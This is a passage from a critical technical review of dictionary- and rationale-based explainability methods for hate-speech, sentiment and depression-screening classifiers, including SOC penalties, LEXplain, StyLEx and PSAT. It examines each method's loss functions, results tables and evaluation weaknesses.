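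The sampling changes what the penalty discourages. As a made-up example, suppose that deleting "black" from a hateful post lowers the score by 3, but by only 0.2 on average after sampling replaces the insult beside it with harmless words. With α = 0.1, a penalty on plain occlusion would be 0.1 × 3² = 0.9, which would strongly discourage the network from recognising the insult. With SOC, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004, so the network can keep using the combination of words as long as "black" has little effect by itself.

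Kennedy and colleagues tested the resulting classifier on 1,586 Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that contain the listed words. They assumed that the articles contain no hate speech except in quotations, so accuracy on the articles is the share that the classifier does not flag. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated most of the experiments, largely with the original code.

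| Training on Gab | F1, original (%) | News accuracy, original (%) | F1, reproduction (%) | News accuracy, reproduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Listed words deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Penalty on plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| Penalty on SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| Penalty on SOC, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | – | – |

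In the original results, the stronger SOC penalty cut false alarms on news articles from 22% to 10% and lowered F1 on Gab by about one point. Deleting the listed words cut false alarms just as well but lowered F1 by more than four points, mainly because the classifier missed more hate speech. The weaker penalty raised F1 by 1.6 points, though that is within the variation between runs.

The penalties had less room to improve results on Stormfront, where ordinary training already left 92.3% of the articles unflagged. The stronger penalty raised this to 95.4% with almost no change in F1. The penalties also raised F1 by two or three points for classifiers trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, but lowered it by one to four points for those trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront.

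Kennedy and colleagues also report that "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places in the ranking of words by importance, while "infection" rose by 2,556. They take these changes as a sign that the network had learned from the context of the group names. The loss penalised the importance of "Muslim", so the rise of "infection", which was not on the list, is more interesting. But "stayed" and "alive" also climbed into the top 20, and neither has much to do with hate.

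Purohit and colleagues got lower scores on Gab throughout than Kennedy and colleagues had, and say they could not confirm the main claim about it, that SOC finds more hate speech than deleting the words does. But their own figures seem to support the claim. Recall was 66.2% with SOC and 56.0% with deletion, a slightly larger gap than in the original study. The more serious discrepancy is on Stormfront, where they consider the original claims confirmed. In their runs, the stronger SOC penalty lowered accuracy on news articles from 91.9% to 90.9%, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had found a rise of three points. Both changes are about the size of the variation between runs, so the benefit of SOC is more secure on Gab than on Stormfront, where it is doubtful.

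They also tried the method on a new set of tweets, where F1 rose from 51.6% to 66.4% with SOC, a far larger improvement than any in the original paper. It would be unwise to rely on this result, because they did not have time to run SOC repeatedly for a more detailed comparison, and the three standard deviations they report for SOC on the tweets are identical to those that Kennedy and colleagues published for Stormfront, which may be a copying error.

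The penalty increased training time less than Liu and Avci's, which multiplied it by thirty. One pass through the Gab data took about 5 minutes with ordinary training, 13 with plain occlusion and 20 with SOC, which is four times as long as ordinary training.

### Changing the explanation without changing the reasons

A network trained to produce certain attributions might learn to do so without changing how it makes decisions. Most research on this possibility uses rationales, the words that people marked in each text, instead of a dictionary. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) treat both as forms of explanation regularisation, which uses a penalty to pull the network's attributions towards words that people chose. These words can be marked in each text or taken from a lexicon applied to all texts. In the paper's tests on six datasets, the technique had little effect on texts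 like those in training but often helped on texts from elsewhere. Lexicons could also provide some of this benefit.

Researchers usually attributed that benefit to the network learning to rely on sensible words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested this explanation in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained classifiers on 6,920 sentences from film reviews, using one attribution method in the penalty, and then examined the classifiers with several other methods not used in training. If the network really relied more on the marked words, every reasonable method should show it.

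The penalty used attention from the network's top layer, a common choice because it takes almost no computation. The table shows the AUC, in per cent, for ranking marked words above unmarked ones, where 50 is chance. Attention rollout combines the attention of all layers. ALTI and DecompX also trace information through the whole network.

| Attribution method used for the check | Ordinary training | Penalty on top-layer attention | Strict limit on attention rollout |
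|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX, including the final classifier | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |

With the ordinary penalty, top-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6, while ALTI changed slightly and the other methods hardly at all. Top-layer attention alone would have suggested that the network now processed reviews as people do. Ferreira and colleagues checked each layer separately and found that only the top one had changed. They think the network kept its old computations in the lower layers, which the penalty could not reach.

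Penalties on whole-network methods are harder to evade, but at first these had little effect either. When the penalty used attention rollout, that method's agreement with the marked words rose only from 27.9 to 28.7. The researchers had chosen training settings for good classification, which left the penalty largely unsatisfied. So they tried a stricter scheme that minimised classification errors only while keeping the penalty close to its lowest achievable value. With this scheme, all five methods showed the network relying more on the marked words (last column of the table).

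This lowered F1 from 94.4% to 91.1% on sentences from the same source and from 91.2% to 89.2% on longer film reviews from IMDb. With a strict limit on another whole-network method, input × gradient, F1 fell from 91.0% to 75.8% on a further set of reviews, with wide variation between runs. The attention penalty had barely changed what the network relied on, but it raised average F1 on all four outside datasets, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. Greater reliance on the marked words therefore can't explain the improvement, at least in this experiment. Ferreira and colleagues used one pre-trained network and one task, sentiment, so results could differ on other tasks.

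### Random words as a control

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, offer an explanation for the improvement. They trained some networks to attend to the words that people had marked, and others to attend to the same number of random words, chosen from the unmarked ones where possible. If the improvement comes from human knowledge, training on random words should not help.

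Random words often helped as much as the marked ones. With 500 film reviews for training and one common form of the penalty, F1 rose from .74 without the penalty to .92 with either set of words. With other forms of the penalty, sometimes the marked words worked better and sometimes the random ones did. SHAP explanations of the trained networks did not follow the changes in attention. The researchers suspect that the penalty acts mainly as noise, which keeps a network from memorising a small training set. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that the networks could learn them only by memorising. The ordinary networks began to memorise the examples, but the penalised ones did not, whichever words they had to attend to.

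Human knowledge did make a difference in a further experiment, in which Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a false clue in the film reviews. In some of the training reviews, they changed the punctuation at the end of sentences to exclamation marks if the review was positive and to question marks if it was negative. They then tested the networks on ordinary reviews and on reviews with the clue reversed.

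When 75% of the training reviews contained the clue, an unpenalised BERT scored an F1 of .55 on ordinary reviews. The best form of the penalty raised this to .83 with the marked words, but only to .57 with random ones. On reviews with the clue reversed, however, BERT scored .00 without the penalty and .01 with the marked words. It had learned more about the words but still followed the punctuation whenever the two conflicted. Another form of the penalty raised the F1 of DeBERTa, a newer model, on the reversed reviews from .05 to .37 with marked words and to .20 with random ones. SHAP did not reveal these differences either, so a classifier's behaviour can change without its explanations visibly changing.

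Other results are just as uneven. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four kinds of language model on six datasets, including one of hateful and offensive posts. The attention penalty helped BERT on test texts from outside the training domain, but the benefit varied by task and model. Marked words score well on sufficiency when they alone are nearly enough for the prediction, but a good score did not indicate whether training on those words would help.

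### How far the findings apply to dictionaries

The identity lists are less vulnerable to the first objection, that a network's explanation can conceal what drives its output, partly because of how attribution is measured. Top-layer attention describes a single step inside the network, but integrated gradients and SOC both depend on how the final score responds to the input. By completeness, if "gay" has an attribution of zero in "I am gay", the other words must account for the whole score. The penalised network scored "I am gay" at 0.141 and "I am straight" at 0.144, so the penalty affected the scores as well as the attributions.

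The other difference is how much the penalty constrains the model. A rationale divides every training text into words that should matter and words that should not, and Ferreira and colleagues found that strict compliance lowers accuracy. With an identity list, the network has to ignore a few dozen words at most and can use all the others, which is probably why Liu and Avci could apply an enormous weight without lowering F1. Success is also easier to check, because one can swap the listed words and see whether the score changes. A list of toxic words with a target of 1 is more like a rationale, and there is no such simple test for it. For LEXplain, which trains a model to explain its decisions with dictionary words, researchers also have to show that the explanations match how the model reached those decisions.

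The objection about random words is harder to dismiss because neither Liu and Avci nor Kennedy and colleagues trained a network with a penalty on randomly chosen words. Part of their gains in F1 could therefore come from the same noise effect. A penalty on random words would be much less likely to shrink the false-positive gap from 2.77 to 0.01, but nobody tested that. Neither team compared its list with one from people who study hate speech or belong to the groups concerned.

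*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) describes a method that needs no word list. It penalises a network for concentrating its attention on a few words, whatever they are, and the paper reports substantial improvements on several measures of bias. After training, researchers can list the words the network still concentrates on most as suspicious terms, so the method produces a dictionary. Herrewijnen and colleagues included this penalty in their comparison and found that it performed about as well as no penalty. They measured classification performance rather than gaps between groups, so their result does not contradict the earlier one.

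## Training a model to explain itself with dictionary words: LEXplain

The toxic-comment classifiers trained with attribution penalties still needed a separate method, such as SHAP or integrated gradients, to explain a decision. *LEXPLAIN* (Ahia, Gonen and colleagues, 2023) used a dictionary to train a classifier that picks out phrases to explain each prediction as it makes it. For example, the classifier trained without the dictionary called "she is the biggest idiot on the planet" toxic but gave the phrase about the planet as its explanation, whereas the one trained with the dictionary gave "the biggest idiot". Ahia and colleagues chose a dictionary because paying people to mark the reasons in every training text is expensive.

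### SelfExplain, the underlying classifier

LEXplain is a modified version of SelfExplain, a classifier that Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues designed to score whole phrases (*SELFEXPLAIN*, 2021). LEXplain works in four steps.

1. A pre-trained language model converts the text into lists of numbers, one list for each word and one, *u*, for the whole text. A final layer turns *u* into a probability for each class.
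2. A parser finds the grammatical phrases in the sentence. These can overlap, as "the biggest idiot" and "is the biggest idiot" do. Each phrase *j* gets a list *u(j)*, the average of the lists for its words.
3. The classifier estimates what it would predict without the phrase, s(j) = softmax(W · (ReLU(u) − ReLU(u(j))) + b). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W and b are learned, and softmax converts the result into probabilities that sum to 1.
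4. The relevance of the phrase is the probability of the label given the whole text minus its probability under s(j). The phrases with the highest relevance are the explanation.

If the classifier gives the example a 0.95 probability of being toxic, and 0.55 without "the biggest idiot", that phrase has a relevance of 0.40. (These numbers are made up.)

Step 3 resembles occlusion, but the classifier reads the full text and then subtracts the numbers for the phrase, rather than reading a shortened text. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that a modern language model's numbers for one word may encode information from any other word in the text. Subtracting the phrase's numbers can therefore also remove information from other words.

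Rajagopal and colleagues checked the scores by removing the top-ranked phrases from 50 film-review sentences. The classifier's accuracy dropped by about 14%, so the phrases had some influence, but the researchers did not report the drop for randomly chosen phrases. The rankings can also be unreliable. For "it's a charming and often affecting journey of people", one of the two top phrases was "of people".

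### The dictionary loss

SelfExplain's training loss penalises wrong predictions from the whole text, from a weighted combination of the s(j), and from similar phrases that the classifier retrieves from its training data. Ahia and colleagues left out the retrieved phrases, which had made no difference in early experiments. They then added a term that applies only to phrases that contain a dictionary word:

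loss = L(whole text) + α₁ · L(combined s(j)) + α₂ · Σ D(s(j), uniform)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it measures the distance from a uniform prediction, which gives every class the same probability. With two classes, and a probability p for one of them,

D = p · ln(2p) + (1 − p) · ln(2(1 − p))

If the classifier still predicts 0.9 toxic and 0.1 harmless without "the biggest idiot", the loss is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2 = 0.368 nats (natural-logarithm units). The loss is zero when both probabilities are 0.5, so training moves the prediction toward 0.5 for each class when a dictionary phrase is missing. If the full text scores 0.95 for toxicity, lowering the score without the phrase from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the phrase's relevance from 0.05 to 0.45.

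The α₁ and α₂ terms conflict, because the α₁ term trains the classifier to find the correct label even when a phrase is missing. The α₂ term, which uses the dictionary, usually has more influence, since α₂ was at least 0.8 and α₁ at most 0.1. The classifier can also satisfy both terms by giving phrases without dictionary words more weight in the combination.

The loss is the same in both directions, which suits toxicity detection poorly. Without its insult, the example is only a statement that someone is on the planet, and a good classifier should classify this as harmless with high confidence. But a prediction of 0.1 toxic and 0.9 harmless also has a loss of 0.368 nats. The insult's relevance would start at 0.85, and training on this loss would push it down to 0.45. The loss therefore raises the relevance of dictionary phrases that had little effect on the prediction and lowers the relevance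 of those that already reversed it.

### Sentences with two insults

The loss is computed by removing one phrase at a time, which causes another problem when a sentence contains two listed insults. Suppose a simple classifier starts at 0, which means undecided, and adds 3 for each insult. "You idiot" totals 3, which gives a 0.95 probability of being toxic. Removing the insult brings the total to 0, which adds nothing to the loss. "You idiot, you moron" totals 6, and removing either insult leaves 3, so the probability is still 0.95. This adds 0.50 nats to the loss, even though the prediction is sensible because the remaining text is still an insult.

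This classifier could lower the loss only by giving each insult less weight, which would make it worse at recognising single insults. A neural network can instead encode both insults in the numbers for each one, so that subtracting "idiot" also subtracts "moron". That would lower the loss, but the relevance of "idiot" would no longer describe the effect of that word alone. Ahia and colleagues don't discuss such sentences, so nobody knows which happens in practice. The problem disappears if a single phrase contains both insults, but the researchers used phrases of at most five words.

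*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) avoided the problem in a model that answers questions about images. It also trained the model to be undecided, but only after removing every region that people had marked as important, when being undecided is reasonable because the evidence is gone. Ying and colleagues combined this with three other uses of the marked regions, and the resulting gain in accuracy did not occur when they marked regions at random. Ahia and colleagues did not run the equivalent test with a dictionary of random words.

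Even the more sensible version may achieve little by itself. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted false clues, such as a coloured square, in images of clothing and compared four ways of steering a classifier towards the clothing. Training the classifier to be undecided without the clothing was the least reliable method and rarely made it more robust. Training it on the clothing alone worked best, with average accuracy gains of up to 4.8 percentage points.

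### Rankings and accuracy

Ahia and colleagues tested LEXplain on film reviews and on two collections of tweets labelled for hateful and abusive language, one published by Davidson and colleagues and the other by Founta and colleagues. For the reviews, they merged two published sentiment lexicons into a list of 2,470 words. For the tweets, they took 350 toxic words from a published lexicon of abusive words and applied the loss only to toxic tweets. They describe the lexicons as high-quality but report no expert review of their own. They also tried a list of non-toxic words, drawn from the most salient words in harmless tweets, but it did not improve the explanations.

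The table lists SelfExplain's result first and LEXplain's second. Both methods used XLNet, the only language model Ahia and colleagues tried.

| Measure | Film reviews | Davidson tweets | Founta tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of dictionary phrases, full dictionary | 0.23 → 0.25 | 0.32 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.33 |
| Rank of dictionary phrases, held-out half | 0.18 → 0.22 | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.31 → 0.35 |
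| Sufficiency, top phrase (%) | 64.99 → 68.00 | 88.16 → 85.12 | 82.25 → 83.79 |
| Sufficiency, top two phrases (%) | 68.90 → 70.00 | 89.00 → 91.10 | 87.37 → 87.79 |
| Accuracy (%) | 93.35 → 93.92 | 96.06 → 96.30 | 93.94 → 94.10 |

The rank scores are mean reciprocal ranks. A dictionary phrase scores 1 in first place, 1/2 in second and 1/4 in fourth, and the final figure is the average. A rise from 0.29 to 0.33 is roughly a move from between third and fourth place to third, which is small given that the loss is designed to promote these phrases.

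For the second row, which is more informative, Ahia and colleagues trained with a random half of the dictionary and then ranked phrases containing words from the other half. These phrases also moved up, by 0.04 in every case, so the classifier learned something more general than the list. Part of the gain could come from closely related words, though, if the random split put "idiot" in one half and "idiots" in the other.

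Accuracy rose slightly on all three datasets, by at most 0.57 points. Ahia and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varies between runs, so the safest conclusion is that the dictionary didn't lower it.

### Sufficiency by retraining

The sufficiency scores in the table measure how accurately a new classifier, trained only on extracts from the texts, reproduces the original classifier's predictions. For LEXplain, the extracts are the top one or two phrases of each text. The ERASER benchmark instead runs the original classifier on the highlighted words alone. Because that classifier was trained on complete texts, it can behave irregularly on fragments, as Kamp and colleagues note. Training a new classifier on the extracts, as Jain and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

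LEXplain scored higher in five of six comparisons. The exception was the top phrase on the Davidson tweets, where the score fell from 88.16% to 85.12%. The published error rates imply that about 83% of those tweets were toxic, so a classifier that ignored the phrases and always answered "toxic" would have scored nearly as high, reproducing roughly 82% of the predictions.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. Jain and colleagues devised it to build a classifier with guaranteed explanations, since the new classifier cannot use any words outside the extract. The guarantee doesn't cover the original classifier, and they say that the scores used to choose the extracts need not be faithful to it. In an extreme case, a method could highlight "the" in every text the original classifier called toxic and "a" in every other text. The new classifier would score 100%, although neither word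 influenced the original decision.

A sufficiency score also needs a comparison with random extracts, which can be surprisingly informative. Jain and colleagues showed crowd workers one random continuous passage from each of 100 film reviews, and the workers still identified 84% of the verdicts, compared with 92% from passages chosen by the researchers' method and 99% from passages chosen by people. Ahia and colleagues report no score for random phrases and acknowledge that LEXplain's explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful.

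### What the judges preferred

For each dataset, three computer-science graduate students compared the two systems' explanations of 50 texts. They could choose one, call both satisfactory, or call neither satisfactory, and the majority decided.

| Majority verdict (%) | Film reviews | Davidson tweets | Founta tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEXplain better | 28 | 24 | 34 |
| SelfExplain better | 10 | 6 | 8 |
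| Both satisfactory | 36 | 24 | 42 |
| Neither satisfactory | 26 | 46 | 16 |

The judges preferred LEXplain's explanations for 43 of the 150 texts and SelfExplain's for 12. They had no preference for the other 95, and they found both explanations unsatisfactory for nearly half of the Davidson tweets.

The judges also saw the predicted label. Someone who knows that a classifier called a tweet toxic will naturally prefer a phrase with an insult in it, whether or not the classifier relied on that phrase, so the result concerns how plausible the explanations seem. A much simpler system, such as one that runs an ordinary classifier and then highlights any phrase with a listed word, might have done equally well. Without a comparison to such a system, it is hard to say what the training contributed. None of the judges was an expert on abusive language, and Ahia and colleagues did not compare their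 lexicons with lists from experts, laypeople or a machine.

LEXplain's explanations can also leave out the words that matter most in a text. For a review that called a film "a lackluster, unessential sequel to the classic disney adaptation" of Peter Pan, it explained the negative classification with "the classic disney adaptation". The loss treats positive and negative dictionary words alike, so it doesn't favour "lackluster".

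### False positives on African American English

Toxicity classifiers often learn a spurious correlation between toxicity and African American English. Ahia and colleagues expected that a classifier that relies on toxic words would rely less on dialect. They measured the false-positive rate, the share of harmless tweets that the classifier labels as toxic.

| Tweets | False positives (%) | Missed toxic tweets (%) |
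|---|---|---|
| Davidson, African American English | 21.69 → 12.05 | 1.10 → 1.59 |
| Davidson, all | 10.98 → 5.99 | 2.48 → 3.24 |
| Founta, African American English | 12.43 → 13.87 | 4.21 → 3.36 |
| Founta, all | 3.94 → 4.24 | 10.05 → 9.03 |

On the Davidson tweets, the false-positive rate for African American English fell by almost half, which Ahia and colleagues present as evidence of greater fairness. But that is a drop from 18 false alarms to 10, among only 83 harmless tweets. The classifier also missed about nine more toxic tweets in the dialect, so its total number of errors hardly changed. On the Founta tweets, the false-positive rate for the dialect rose.

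False positives fell just as steeply across all Davidson tweets. The rate for African American English stayed at about twice the overall rate on those tweets and slightly above three times on the Founta tweets. This suggests that the dictionary made the classifier less likely to call any tweet toxic on Davidson and more likely to on Founta, without much weakening the link between dialect and false positives.

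The labels add further uncertainty. A statistical model assigned the dialects, and Ahia and colleagues note that the people who labelled the tweets for toxicity were not members of the group and lacked social context. They also warn that a lexicon can introduce its own biases.

### StyLEx: learning from marked words

Hayati, Park and colleagues (2022), in *StyLEx*, trained classifiers to explain themselves with words that people had marked in particular sentences. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) and *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) do the same for hate speech. Both describe penalizing the model for disagreeing with the marked words, but only on harmful posts, much as LEXplain's loss applies only to toxic tweets.

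StyLEx limits how much people have to mark by starting from only 500 sentences. In each sentence, three crowd workers had marked the words that conveyed one of eight styles, such as politeness, offensiveness or fear. Hayati and colleagues trained a model on these sentences, used it to mark the words in much larger datasets, and trained the final classifiers on the result. Each classifier first scores every word for style, then combines those scores with other information about the sentence to make its prediction. It can therefore produce sensible word scores and still base its prediction on something else.

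StyLEx classified about as well as an ordinary BERT. Its largest gain was on polite and impolite emails from outside the training data, where F1 rose from 71.45% to 74.18%. Its word scores correlated with people's marks on unseen sentences at 0.44 on average, compared with 0.04 for integrated gradients applied to BERT. StyLEx also did better in all 16 tests that measured sufficiency by retraining.

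Hayati and colleagues also compared the highlighted words with existing dictionaries of emotional and offensive words. On average, 57% of sentences had at least one dictionary word among StyLEx's top words, compared with 37% for integrated gradients. The researchers call these dictionaries "expert-curated", but the makers of the emotion lexicon used Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work marketplace, according to the title of the paper that introduced it. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether the highlighted words match experts' judgments.

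In the human evaluation, three Mechanical Turk workers saw each of 160 sentences with two sets of highlights and chose the more understandable set. The paper reports the result as 72.5% in favour of StyLEx in one place and as an "overall gain of 27.5%" in another. The two figures add up to 100%, so most likely the majority preferred StyLEx for 116 sentences and integrated gradients for 44. LEXplain's result looks similar if we count only the texts on which its judges had a preference, since they chose LEXplain for 78% of those. But the StyLEx workers had to choose one set, so we don't know how often they would have found both explanations equally good or equally bad.

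## A clinical lexicon inside the model: depression screening with PSAT

PSAT (process knowledge-infused cross attention) is a classifier that screens Reddit posts for signs of depression. It keeps its dictionary inside the network and compares every post with it, whereas LEXplain needs its dictionary only during training. Dalal, Tilwani and colleagues designed PSAT around the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that clinicians use, so that its explanations would name symptoms instead of isolated words (*A Cross Attention Approach to Diagnostic Explainability Using Clinical Practice Guidelines*, 2023). Dalal and colleagues published a revised version in a medical informatics journal in 2024.

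### The questionnaire and its lexicon

The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9) asks how often in the past two weeks a person has been bothered by each of nine problems: little interest or pleasure, low mood, disturbed sleep, tiredness, changes in appetite, feelings of failure, trouble concentrating, unusual slowness or restlessness, and thoughts of death or self-harm. According to *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics*, each answer scores from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so the total runs from 0 to 27. Someone bothered nearly every day by only low mood and tiredness would score 6.

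Posts rarely show how long a symptom lasted. The tweet "so tired, so drained, so done" is about tiredness, but it could describe one evening or a fortnight. A classifier can therefore identify which of the nine questions a post relates to, but usually not how its writer would score on them.

The lexicon behind PSAT comes from Yazdavar, Al-Olimat and colleagues (2017), in *Semi-Supervised Approach to Monitoring Clinical Depressive Symptoms in Social Media*. They worked with a psychologist to list terms that depressed people might use for each PHQ-9 symptom, then added synonyms from a thesaurus and from Urban Dictionary, a crowd-written dictionary of slang. After experts refined it over several rounds, the lexicon had more than 1,620 terms in nine categories. Because many terms are ambiguous, they used a term only where the surrounding text had a negative tone. For example, "cut" refers to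 an accident in "Cut my finger opening a can of fruit" but to self-harm in "scars don't heal when you keep cutting".

Dalal and colleagues turned the lexicon into an ontology, a structured list of phrases. Each entry contains a phrase, its category (one of the nine questions), and a code from SNOMED CT, an international catalogue of clinical terms. A clinician can look up the code to see which medical concept the phrase is meant to express.

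Psychologists checked the original lexicon, but it is less clear how much of the ontology anyone checked. Dalal and colleagues say that mental health practitioners took part, and in the 2023 version practitioners helped design three extra categories for behaviour that the PHQ-9 leaves out. That version also drew entries from slang dictionaries, general-purpose word databases, a diagnostic interview and the Mayo Clinic's website. Some entries are hard to defend, such as "low iron" and "ferritin effect" (ferritin is a protein that stores iron) for the appetite question. The SNOMED codes probably came from an automatic search, since the paper cites a tutorial on using a program to query the catalogue.

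Software alone chose the phrases that PSAT looks for in posts. Phrase-extraction programs proposed about 10,000 candidates in the 2023 version and about 18,000 in the final one, of which Dalal and colleagues kept 4,700. They ranked the candidates by TF-IDF, a score that favours phrases that are frequent in one document and rare in the others, whether or not they are clinically relevant.

### One block for each question

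PSAT classifies a post in four steps.

1. It replaces the text with a sequence of phrases from the list of 4,700, such as "feeling low" or "can't leave the bed", each represented by a list of numbers.
2. A self-attention layer adjusts each phrase's numbers in the light of the other phrases in the post.
3. Nine cross-attention blocks, one per PHQ-9 question, compare the phrases with the ontology's entries for that question. (The 2023 version had twelve blocks because of the three extra categories.)
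4. A final layer combines the nine results into a prediction.

Cross-attention works on three sets of numbers. The queries Q come from the post, and the keys K and values V come from the ontology. For question *k*, the block computes

z(k) = softmax( Q · K(k)ᵀ / √d ) · V(k)

where d is the length of the lists. The product of Q and K measures how well a phrase matches each entry, softmax turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, and the block returns the average of the entries' values under those weights.

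Suppose the tiredness question had just three entries, "drained", "exhausted" and "lazy", and the phrase "can't get out of bed" matched them with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the block's output would consist mostly of the value for "drained". (The entries and scores are made up.)

The final layer therefore receives only mixtures of dictionary entries, not the post itself. This is a softer version of a classifier based on dictionary counts, and such a network is less able to rely on a missing full stop. It can still use other irrelevant clues. If a phrase typical of one forum helps predict the label, training can match that phrase to whichever entry gives the right answer, and the explanation will then include a symptom that the post doesn't mention.

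The weights also don't show which question most affected the decision. Softmax makes them sum to 1 in every block, even when the question has nothing to do with the post. Match scores of −4, −5 and −6 in the appetite block would produce the same weights as 2, 1 and 0 in the tiredness block. The final layer multiplies each block's output by learned weights and adds up the results, so a better measure would be each question's share of that sum, which is its exact contribution to the score. Dalal and colleagues instead compare questions by how similar the highlighted phrases are to the entries.

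Two further steps produce the explanation that a practitioner reads. A program first compares the phrases that received the most attention with the ontology's concepts and keeps only matches with a cosine similarity above 0.80 (1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction). GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, then writes a paragraph based on the post and the matched concepts.

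In the paper's main example, a person whose business has failed mentions "poor eating habits" and "difficulty having sleep", and adds "I'm really tired of failure". The resulting paragraph refers to "poor appetite", difficulty falling and staying asleep, and a "feeling of tiredness". These are the questionnaire's terms, but eating badly is different from having a poor appetite, and being tired of failure is not fatigue. A clinician who read only the paragraph might count symptoms that the person never reported.

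### Classification results

Dalal and colleagues tested PSAT on four collections of Reddit posts.

- CLEF eRisk has up to 2,000 posts and comments for each of 828 users, of whom 79 said they had clinical depression.
- PRIMATE has 2,003 posts, with yes-or-no labels for whether each one answers each of the nine PHQ-9 questions.
- CAMS has 5,051 posts, labelled with one of six causes of distress, such as a relationship or a job, and with the phrases that led annotators to that label.
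- A suicide-risk collection covers 500 users, whom experts assigned to five levels of risk. For this test, the researchers replaced the nine PHQ-9 blocks with five blocks based on a suicide-risk scale.

They compared PSAT with ten language models and, on CAMS only, two simpler classifiers. The strongest of these were ClinicalT5, MentalBART and MentaLLAMA, all trained on clinical or mental-health text. In the table, MCC is the correlation between predictions and labels, where 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect agreement. AKC is the paper's own measure of explanation quality.

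| Model | eRisk, F1 | eRisk, MCC | eRisk, AKC | PRIMATE, F1 | PRIMATE, MCC | PRIMATE, AKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35.6 | 23.6 | 3.8 | 55.4 | 33.8 | 17.7 |
| ClinicalT5 | 58.0 | 39.9 | 10.3 | 56.2 | 34.7 | 19.6 |
| MentalBART | 58.2 | 39.7 | 9.8 | 54.4 | 33.2 | 18.5 |
| MentaLLAMA | 56.1 | 39.5 | 9.1 | 56.4 | 34.2 | 19.2 |
| PSAT | 59.3 | 44.4 | 11.6 | 61.6 | 39.8 | 21.5 |

PSAT did best on both collections, a good result for a network that took about two hours to train. Its lead on eRisk is uncertain because a 30% test set would contain only about 24 of the depressed users, so a one-point gap in recall corresponds to less than one person. On PRIMATE the lead is about five points. On suicide risk, PSAT's accuracy was 72.1%, slightly below MentaLLAMA's 73.3%.

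The PRIMATE labels are in doubt, and a classifier scored against them gets credit for reproducing any errors in them. Dalal and colleagues call the collection a gold standard and report an agreement of 0.85 among mental health professionals, where 1 is perfect. Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias had a mental health professional relabel posts for *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why* (2024) and found a notable number of false positives. The problem was worst for loss of interest or pleasure.

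The CAMS results look too good. PSAT scored a perfect F1 of 1.0 on posts about bias or abuse, although the annotators' overall agreement was only 0.61. It scored 0.83 on four of the other five causes and 0.66 on the fifth. All six scores are close to multiples of one sixth, which would be a strange coincidence if the test set had about 1,500 posts, as the 30% split implies. The scores may come from a much smaller sample.

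None of these tests isolates the effect of the lexicon, because the other models also differ from PSAT in size, structure and training text. A fair test would compare PSAT with the same network after replacing its lexicon with random phrases, or with symptom lists written by laypeople or a language model.

### Average Knowledge Capture

Average Knowledge Capture (AKC) is meant to measure whether a model attends to clinically relevant phrases. The paper describes it as the sum of the cosine similarities between the highlighted phrases and the concepts in the PHQ-9 ontology, divided by the number of posts and the number of concepts. PSAT scored highest on all four collections. Its largest lead was on CAMS, where it scored 50.4 and ClinicalT5 scored 23.7.

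The printed formula doesn't match that description. Each pair of phrase *w* and concept *c* contributes

cos(w, c) · log( cos(w, c) )

which is never positive for similarities between 0 and 1, although all the reported scores are. A missing minus sign would fix this but create another problem. A close match with a similarity of 0.9 would then contribute 0.09, and a poor match with a similarity of 0.4 would contribute 0.37, about four times as much. The researchers' code presumably does something else.

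The paper's account of MentaLLAMA's low AKC on suicide risk is also puzzling. It attributes the low score to the model's wordy explanations, but both the formula and the description sum over the phrases without dividing by their number, so extra phrases with some similarity to the concepts should raise the score.

Even with a correct formula, AKC couldn't show that PSAT's explanations are good, because the same ontology supplies both the entries the network uses and the standard for judging it. A system that highlighted "hopeless" and "exhausted" in every post, regardless of content, would score well. AKC is more informative for models built without the ontology, such as BERT, because it shows how much of their attention falls on symptom vocabulary. Testing PSAT against a held-out half of the dictionary, as in LEXplain, would have made the evaluation less circular.

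The phrases that annotators marked in CAMS are a more independent standard, because the annotators were looking for causes of distress, not PHQ-9 symptoms. Dalal and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each model's highlights were to these phrases. PSAT scored 0.47, ClinicalT5 0.39 and MentaLLAMA 0.38. This is the paper's best evidence that the highlights are plausible, though CAMS is also the collection with the suspicious F1 scores.

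### Explanations by psychologists

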